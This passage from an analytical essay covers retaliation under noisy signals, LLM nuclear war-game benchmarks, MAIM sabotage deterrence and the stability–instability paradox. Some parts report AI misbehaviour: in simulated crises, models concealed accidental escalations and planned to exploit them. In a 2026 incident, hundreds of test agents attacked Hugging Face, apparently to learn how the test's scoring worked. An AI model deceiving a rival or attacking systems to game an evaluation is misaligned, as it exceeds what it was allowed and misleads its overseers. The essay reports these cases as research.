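| 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 6.25% | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | 0% | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

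(Fudenberg and colleagues give both figures for the first entry in the fifth column.)

In the last three rows, people excused a first attack much more often when it could have been an accident, and many of them said afterwards that this was why. They were also slightly more lenient at the lower error rate than at the higher one. This surprised Fudenberg and colleagues, since rarer errors should make an attack look more deliberate.

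A rough calculation helps explain this. At the higher error rate, 76 percent of players meant to cooperate in round 1, so accidents caused about 31 percent of the attacks in that round. At the lower rate, 87 percent meant to cooperate, and accidents again caused about 31 percent of the attacks. The share was the same because errors and deliberate opening attacks were both about half as common at the lower rate.

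Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which mixture of 20 candidate strategies best explained people's choices. In the three high-error versions with cooperative equilibria, tit-for-tat accounted for only 6 to 9 percent of players, and Pavlov for none. Between 60 and 63 percent used lenient strategies, such as attacking only after two attacks in a row. Some of these players never forgave. The most common strategy at a benefit of 4, used by 28 percent of players, was to wait for three consecutive rounds containing an attack and then attack forever.

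Most of this leniency seems to have come from players counting attacks, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does. Others could exploit this by attacking every other round, but hardly anyone in the experiment did. The best exploitative plan would have earned about 6 percent more than the best cooperative strategy at a benefit of 4, and almost no more at a benefit of 8. But players spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision and earned about $22 for the session. An intelligence service with months to study A's habits would be more likely to learn how to exploit them.

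When the benefit of cooperation was 8, 23 percent of players always attacked, although their expected payoff was 29 percent below that of the best strategy in use. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players hadn't learned how much they could earn by cooperating, partly because some of them almost never tried it. A state that always expects hostility could likewise remain wrong about its rivals because it almost never tries cooperating with them.

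Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the result in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The result is good evidence that people make allowances for accidents when they know the error rate and see every move. It is weaker evidence about contrition, because contrite tit-for-tat wasn't among the 20 candidate strategies. Both players also saw the same moves, so false alarms were impossible.

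Private signals are a harder test of cooperation. In 2019, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette reported an experiment that compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same repeated game. People sustained cooperation under all three, and were more lenient when the signals were noisy. They cooperated more than the conflict trap or Wolitzky's result on private tripwires would suggest. One likely reason is that the trap assumes short-sighted players, whereas people who expect more rounds have a reason to test whether peace is still possible.

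### Single decisions in a crisis

Laboratory games leave out the kind of attack, which may matter as much as its size. In survey experiments also published in 2019, Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks they considered equally large. This suggests that the means of attack can mark a threshold in Kahn's sense. If so, A's public might tolerate B's sabotage of a cluster by malware more readily than the same damage by missile. But survey respondents face no consequences for approving of retaliation, and a government can retaliate without telling the public.

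More recently, researchers have given such decisions to language models. The results are direct evidence about the models, which matters if governments use them for advice, but only weak evidence about how officials would act. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early war games run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, most models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues then compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

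Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state had to choose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order.

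The share of answers in which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini had the highest rates of both nuclear use (1.9 percent of answers) and no escalation (58 percent). Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models.

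All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A government that asked a model how to answer a suspected attack could therefore get different advice if it asked again. That inconsistency would itself act as noise, since a rival would see the chosen response and might look for a reason behind it. The benchmark can't show how the exchange would continue, because it doesn't include a rival's reply.

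*GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests language models on the two games used throughout the formal literature. Its 1,535 stories about AI risks each have the payoffs of a simple game. They include 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one story, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Across 15 models and six types of game, the models failed to choose the action with the best total result 39 percent of the time.

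| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperated in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

Cobben and colleagues count every refusal to cooperate as a failure, but a self-interested player should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The stag hunts reveal more about spirals, because a player there has no reason to defect unless it distrusts the other. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to following the payoffs. GPT-5.2 went against them, cooperating more in the prisoner's dilemmas than in the stag hunts. If A and B both relied on GPT-5.2 in a stag hunt, they would usually fail to reach the peace they both preferred. Changes to the rules improved results by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best. However, each story involves a single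 choice, so neither side has an earlier attack to retaliate against.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

The closest test of retaliation after an error is *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne adapted these actions from Kahn's ladder and hid their numerical ranks from the models.

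When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. The model was told that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the harsher action and couldn't tell that it was unintended. In work on tit-for-tat, this kind of accident is called an implementation error.

Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted the models to consider disclosing them, but none told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to benefit from the mistake instead, which is the opposite of contrition. Gemini, for instance, wrote that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception" to keep its gains.

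The rivals treated accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. The models took roughly 650 actions and went well beyond their announced intentions in about 105 of them. Accidents caused at most 44 percent of these overshoots, even if every accident produced one. Assuming that an overshoot was deliberate therefore wasn't unreasonable, but the rivals were too sure of it.

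The design also encouraged suspicion by reminding each model of its rival's worst overshoots under the heading "significant past deceptions", although the list could not distinguish accidents from lies. Kahn expected a government to accept a single nuclear explosion as an accident or a limited episode. These games are evidence that models in this setting would not, but a real government would have other sources of information and might receive an apology.

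Accidents also determined how far some crises escalated. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Only Gemini chose it, in a scenario where it was told that the enemy was about to strike and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions one and three rungs lower, which were close enough to the top for an error to cause full nuclear war.

Payne's most striking figure, that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use, needs more caution because it counts every action at or above that rung, including two higher rungs described as threats or preparations. It is also a share of whole games, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini's 1.9 percent rate of nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of a nuclear strike, 45 percent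 of games that long would include at least one.

The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions, but that may reflect a response to these incentives as much as a bias towards conflict.

For the same reason, Payne's evidence that threats fail is hard to apply elsewhere. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, and after 14 or 18 percent of those at or above tactical use, depending on which of his two counts is used. They de-escalated after 27 percent of explicit conditional threats. Knowing whether the threats helped or hurt would require comparing these rates with how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions.

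Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, which collected nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, found similar differences. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so badly hurt their results. A government would therefore need to know which model was advising its rival, as well as what that rival wanted.

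Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, and it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all eight. A low discount factor predicts this change, since a side that is losing on the last turn has no future cooperation to protect. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which described threats to national survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. He also notes that newer versions of the models might behave differently. Still, a model that shows restraint in an open-ended test might not do so when its government believes that an AI race is about to end.

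## Sabotage and deterrence between AI rivals

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make sabotage between A and B a matter of policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a state that strikes first can expect a devastating reply. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

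### What triggers sabotage

B would sabotage A's project because A was making a bid for dominance, even if A had attacked nobody. The clearest example in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. A might use the resulting AI to develop weapons that B couldn't counter, or might lose control of it, which could endanger every country. Either risk gives B a reason to stop A, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect A to foresee this and hold back. They don't want states to sabotage data centres that only run consumer services.

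Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps.

| Step | Examples | Threshold below the step |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications and facilities | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, secretly degrading a training run | Covert sabotage |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant | Overt sabotage |
| Physical strike | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Kinetic |
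| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Broader hostilities |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and accept inspections. They compare the limit on fortification to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable.

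If B caused the failure of A's cluster, its act belongs on the second step. Hendrycks and colleagues want every side to recognise sabotage for what it is, but they also value covert attacks because these leave few signs and do little diplomatic damage. These two aims of the proposal conflict, because B can't use a covert attack to warn A to stop if A blames the failure on a cooling pump.

### Prevention in place of punishment

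In the retaliation models, B attacks and A retaliates. Under MAIM, B sabotages A's research because the research alarms it, and A must then decide whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. B acts to remove a threat, and the prospect of losing the project deters A regardless of who might destroy it.

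Prevention makes the threat easier to believe. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack can't undo the damage, but B can still avoid its loss by acting in time. For the same reason, B needs less evidence. It does best to sabotage A's project if

probability of a bid > cost of sabotage / (chance that sabotage works × loss from an unopposed bid).

Suppose B loses 1 by attempting sabotage, the attempt works half the time, and B would lose 20 from an unopposed bid. B should then attempt sabotage if the probability of a bid is above 10 percent, whereas the defender's threshold in the one-suspect deterrence game was 33 percent.

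If B requires a lower probability of a bid before it sabotages, it deters more bids but makes more mistakes. In that game, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the side under suspicion misbehaved in 2.4 percent of rounds. If B acts on a probability of 10 percent, it sabotages after every alarm once A bids in more than about 0.6 percent of rounds. But nine tenths of B's sabotage then hits projects that weren't bids for dominance, up from two thirds.

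Retaliation matters after all, because B's cost of sabotage includes A's likely reply. If the expected reply raises that cost from 1 to 5, B needs to be 50 percent sure that A's project is a real bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the prospect of retaliation could deter sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear reply. A's threat to retaliate protects an innocent project from hasty sabotage, but it also protects a real bid. To retaliate, A has to know whether it was sabotaged and by whom, so false alarms and misidentification matter again.

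Prevention is also a weak punishment. Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try. If A gains 10 from success and loses 1 from a failed attempt, it does better by trying unless sabotage works more than 91 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful against a determined rival, because it would force the rival to spend money on protection, steer it towards less dangerous research, and reveal its intentions if it pressed on. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but in making it they concede that the threat may fail to deter.

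### Faults, visibility and suspects

Large training clusters fail often. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, or nearly eight a day. It traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A can't treat every failure as a sign of sabotage, so its false-alarm rate depends on how many ordinary faults look suspicious. Suppose its engineers flag 1 percent of ordinary faults and half of all sabotage, and B sabotages the cluster once in those 54 days. The engineers would flag about four ordinary faults, and a flagged failure would have only an 11 percent chance of being sabotage.

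Quiet sabotage is even harder to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is difficult to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Deterrence weakens severely when few attacks are detected. In the earlier example of punishment for a fixed time, with a 60 percent detection rate, permanent punishment could deter any sabotage whose gain was worth less than 5.4 peaceful rounds. If A detects only 10 percent of attacks, that limit falls to about 0.5 rounds.

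B has a similar problem when it tries to judge A's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms matter too. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might conclude that China was racing ahead and respond with sabotage.

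Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for intelligence services to follow, and that many laboratories work at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying on them could cause a crisis, because the access a state uses to monitor a rival also lets it steal from that rival. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for judgements of this kind, and there are too few known cases to estimate one.

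A's suspects would also include states that are not its competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even A's allies would have good reason to fear a recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. They also suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it had no other way to stop its rivals. Each of these states would have a motive to sabotage A, and in the attribution model each plausible culprit makes it harder to blame the others.

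### How much dominance is worth

The gain from striking first depends on whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. If dominance is worth more to B than peace, g exceeds 1 and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance fails.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between rivals would be so large. They note that the United States led China by only about six months in the years up to 2025, that China could probably steal an American model, and that a state might keep nuclear forces that AI couldn't disable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Both sides are forecasting a process that nobody has observed from start to finish.

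A state's fear of being dominated might matter more than whether a rival would actually dominate it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. They see two obstacles. A state that AI has made dominant may think it has little to lose by breaking promises that would have serious consequences to break today, and a government's intentions can change, especially once it has that much power.

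But partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival can also doubt that dominance is possible and that the United States will achieve it. Suppose B assigns a probability of one half to dominance being possible, one half to the United States achieving it if it is, and one half to the United States then abusing its power. The danger is 12.5 percent, above the 10 percent at which B turned to sabotage in the earlier example. If American promises reduce the last probability to one third, the danger falls to 8.3 percent and B holds back.

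### Accidents in 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows that an AI system can commit a hostile act its operator didn't intend, and that the operator may not find out for days. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

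On 26 August, the AI evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring system worked. OpenAI had learned of its own part in the attack four days after the public knew about the attack, and METR's account of the motive came five weeks after that.

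Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese developer's systems instead. Chinese investigators might have found hundreds of agents from a leading American laboratory working together. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers viewed the abilities of private American firms as an extension of state power. Beijing could easily have suspected a government operation. If Washington had asked OpenAI on 17 July and passed on a denial, the denial would have been false, even though it was made in good faith.

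The attack resembles the implementation errors in the formal models, except that the side responsible didn't know what it had done. Contrite tit-for-tat fails in that case. But the incident is weak evidence of how states would behave, because the attacker and the victim were both companies and OpenAI eventually published what it had found.

The other incident took longer to report. The unintended access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June, and the Australian government received a report of it in September.

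Delays of this length matter in a short race. If the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in any month, δ is 0.95 when A can reply within a week and 0.51 when it needs three months. With the standard payoffs, tit-for-tat deters only if δ is at least 0.67, so it would work at the speed of the July investigation but not at the speed of the September report.

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to discuss such events. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

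The channel could let a victim share an alarm instead of keeping it private, which can prevent a permanent conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But a government can share only what it knows, and in the week after the July attack, the United States could have offered little more than a promise to investigate. To make that promise credible, it would need quick access to companies' records and some way to show China that it had reported their contents honestly.

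### Red lines and the alternatives to MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM is that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. A rival can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough red line, and that vague ones can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, for instance, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

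A vague line may deter a cautious state that stays far from it. It works less well when both sides are racing, because A may believe its latest training run is acceptable while B believes A has started a bid for dominance.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that even a clear red line would help if a recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years. They add that inspections could support an earlier red line if the recursion itself came too late to serve as one. If Abecassis is right, B would have to act on early and ambiguous signs, when false alarms are most likely.

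Arnold describes how this could lead each side to expect an attack as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so to feel pressure to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race itself and argue that MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. Their argument is stronger for inspections, which would improve the evidence, than for better sabotage tools, which make it easier to act on bad evidence.

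Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), judges that a regime of threatened sabotage would probably be safer than an international arms race. Mutual threats could keep AI capabilities low without any agreement, but states might still build an AI that nobody could control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence could work for a time but not indefinitely, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let states make progress without huge data centres. They also worry that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend on missiles. A state that wrongly believed a data centre held its rival's most advanced project might then strike it and risk nuclear war. Leaders who had never accepted the logic of MAIM might not realise that their research was provoking an attack.

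Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, since a race could also lead to nuclear escalation and they can't say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. They prefer agreements with verification and penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would accept such agreements only if they could already detect and stop violations, and therefore see deterrence as a step towards cooperation. The stability–instability paradox concerns whether fear of a wider war would restrain covert sabotage or encourage it.

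### What the AI-race models assume about error

Several recent models of the AI race include delays or doubts about a rival's character, but they leave out false alarms and misidentification. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the leader gets ahead of safety research, both risk disaster. They can avoid this by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research. In the basic version, each sees the other's progress perfectly.

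In an extension, each developer sees the other's internal progress only after a fixed lag, so a developer can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is, while at intermediate risk it survives if the lag is short enough. At high risk, pacing survives any lag because the danger alone makes both developers hold back.

The length of lag that pacing can withstand depends heavily on the disaster rate beyond the safety limit. Suppose racing at full speed raises a developer's profits at a rate of 100 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 50 percent, safety advances at half of full speed, and both developers discount the future at 60 percent a year. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.3 per year, pacing can withstand a lag of up to seven months. At 0.4, it can withstand a lag of up to 27 months. Pacing is impossible below 0.25,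 and the lag no longer matters at 0.5 or above.

In this model, observations can be delayed but are always accurate. At intermediate risk, the developers sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from it, so a single false reading would start a permanent race. At high risk, a false reading would do no harm, because each developer does best to keep pacing whatever it sees.

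Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study developers that cannot resume racing once they stop. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and each may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, much like the bad type in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

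At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse. It lets each developer wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Better monitors could have a similar effect in the sequential spiral game, although the problem there was false alarms.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a huge prize for the winner and finds that verification slows development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. One plausible reason is that reliable evidence of an imminent breakthrough gives a rival its strongest motive to act.

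*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI if that state wins. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values they are in an assurance game, so a mistaken report that the rival was racing could start a race.

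Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the rivals' relative progress to later work, but they expect it to make a pause easier to sustain, while Arnold fears it will make a pause harder to sustain. The Roussel model doesn't include sabotage, so a state that overestimates its rival's progress can race or pause but can't attack the rival's data centres by mistake.

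## The stability–instability paradox

If two rivals are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to attack the other in smaller ways. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, credit the British strategist Liddell Hart with a clear statement of it in 1956. Later writers usually cite a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose argument has four steps:

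1. Each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear first strike.
2. Neither side will therefore start an all-out nuclear war, and each knows this about the other.
3. The victim of a smaller attack won't answer it with nuclear war either, because that would also be suicidal.
4. An attacker therefore has to fear only a fight at the lower level, and will attack more often than if it feared a nuclear war.

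Snyder concluded that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance", in a passage quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*

The third step is the weakest. A state that would never choose nuclear war might still stumble into one, and brinkmanship exploits that possibility. Jervis restated the paradox in 1984, but Bailo and Goldsmith point out that he ultimately doubted its conclusion, because an attacker couldn't be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

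American planners worried about the paradox in Europe. In the mid-1950s, most analysts thought the Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's, although later scholars questioned this. The United States had threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, but the threat became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. According to Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), the United States responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire and deployed tactical nuclear weapons that an invasion would probably draw into the fighting.

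### Kapur's opposite reading

Kapur argues that in South Asia the danger of escalation encourages small attacks. Pakistan is weaker than India in conventional forces and wants to change the border in Kashmir. If nuclear war were out of the question, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with its full army, so Pakistan would be foolish to attempt an incursion. But India worries that a full-scale war might turn nuclear, so Pakistan can make a limited attack and expect a limited response. The danger also attracts foreign mediators, who may get Pakistan a better settlement than it could get alone.

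Kapur complains that other scholars use the paradox's name for both mechanisms. Some attribute violence in South Asia to a fear of nuclear escalation, while others attribute it to the belief that escalation won't happen. The difference matters for policy because measures that make nuclear war less likely invite small attacks if Snyder's mechanism is at work, but discourage them if Kapur's is.

Kapur's mechanism works only within limits. If even a small incursion were likely to lead straight to nuclear war, Pakistan wouldn't risk one.

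### Power against risk

Powell's (2015) *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* offers a model that can accommodate both views. A nuclear-armed challenger decides how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force improves its chance of winning if the fight stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. The defender then decides whether to resist in a way that adds to the risk. Powell finds that when the risk rises more steeply with force, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. The challenger also uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

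A much simpler calculation than Powell's shows how this can happen. Suppose the stronger side uses a share m of its full force to win a prize worth 1. It wins with probability m and causes a nuclear war with probability sm², where s is the risk at full force. Each side loses 100 in a nuclear war. The stronger side's expected gain is m − 100sm², which is highest at m = 1/(200s), or at full force if 1/(200s) is above 1.

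| Risk at full force (s) | Force the stronger side uses | Chance of nuclear war | Chance that the weaker side keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.13% | 75% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 90% |

The effect on peace depends on which side is the aggressor. If the stronger side wants to take something, as NATO feared the Soviet Union did, a higher s restrains it, and a more stable nuclear balance removes that restraint, which is Snyder's paradox. If a weaker state has already seized the prize and the stronger one wants it back, a higher s restrains the retaliation. Suppose the seizure itself lowers the weaker state's payoff by 0.3 and carries no nuclear risk. The weaker state then expects to lose 0.8 when s is 0.5 percent and to gain about 0.3 when s is 2 percent, as Kapur's argument predicts.

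The steepest trade-off in the table produces the lowest chance of nuclear war, but only because the stronger side judges its situation correctly. If that side mistakenly used full force when s was 5 percent, the chance of nuclear war would be 5 percent instead of 0.05 percent.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more risk. In Schram's model, accidents accumulate over time, and evenly matched sides fight for longer. If x is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and k measures how often accidents cause a nuclear war relative to how quickly wars end without one, the chance of a nuclear war is

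kx(1 − x) / (1 + kx(1 − x)).

With k = 0.1, the chance is 2.4 percent if the sides are equal and 0.9 percent if the defender is 90 percent likely to win. A state that fears accidents may therefore send more troops to end the fighting quickly. Schram also finds that when neither side values the prize much, more nuclear risk can make the defender unwilling to fight, so the challenger takes the prize unopposed.

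### India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and fought India in the Kargil sector for about eight weeks. More than 1,000 people died. India drove the Pakistani forces back without crossing the line.

The political scientist Šumit Ganguly thought Kargil closely matched the paradox. Kapur replies that Snyder's logic can't explain why Pakistan was bold and India held back, because a low risk of nuclear war should have encouraged India, the stronger side, to strike hard.

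Scholars also disagree about why India showed restraint. Ganguly attributes it to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kapur later quoted V.P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, as saying that political leaders wanted international support. If Malik was right, fear of nuclear weapons did less to protect Pakistan than Kapur's theory suggests, at least in that war. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle which explanation is right. They also criticise Kapur for citing former prime minister Benazir Bhutto's remark that Pakistan's nuclear capability deterred war as evidence that it emboldened Pakistan, although a government can feel protected without becoming more aggressive.

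In 2025, India showed less restraint. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied any involvement. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Snyder's argument can explain these four days if both governments were confident they could fight without a nuclear war, and Kapur's can if Pakistan sponsored the attack and counted on fear of escalation to limit India's reply. India's short, forceful response resembles the behaviour predicted by Schram, who cites India's actions in Kashmir in 2019 as an earlier example. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival with a conventional threat if it has an option that would succeed without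 crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. India may have thought it had such an option.

The India–Pakistan crisis is weak evidence for choosing among theories, because so many of them fit it in hindsight. How much of the crisis the paradox can explain also depends on who was behind the Pahalgam attack, which is disputed. If Pakistan's government had no part in it, the paradox may help explain India's strikes, but it can't explain the killings that led to them.

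### Statistical tests

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. When both states had them, war was much less likely, but the states took more risks in less intense disputes, which Rauchhaus took as support for the paradox. When only one state had them, disputes and war were both more likely.

*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

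Bell and Miller (2015) made the main challenge to Rauchhaus in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They note that earlier results implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausibly large effect. Using methods they considered more appropriate, including a control for earlier conflict, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. In a summary for LSE (2013), they allowed that nuclear weapons might still deter some wars, such as wars of conquest.

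These studies compare nuclear pairs with other pairs, but Snyder's argument concerns how stable the balance is between two nuclear states. Kroenig and Trager tested his argument more directly in an unpublished draft. They counted a pair as stable in a given year if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Between 1950 and 1992, stable pairs had militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force, in 10 percent of yearly observations, compared with 4 percent for unstable pairs.

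After controls for distance, trade and other factors, the estimated yearly chance of a dispute was 0.5 percent for stable pairs and 0.05 percent for unstable ones. This tenfold difference is very imprecise, because the analysis includes only 46 disputes. Both 95 percent confidence intervals start at practically zero, and they reach 3.4 percent for stable pairs and 0.4 percent for unstable ones.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that most pairs of states make poor comparisons. A study that includes every pair gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. Nuclear pairs also differ greatly from each other. In Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010, five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for more than four fifths of the group's conflict. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the conflict but only 2 percent of the observations.

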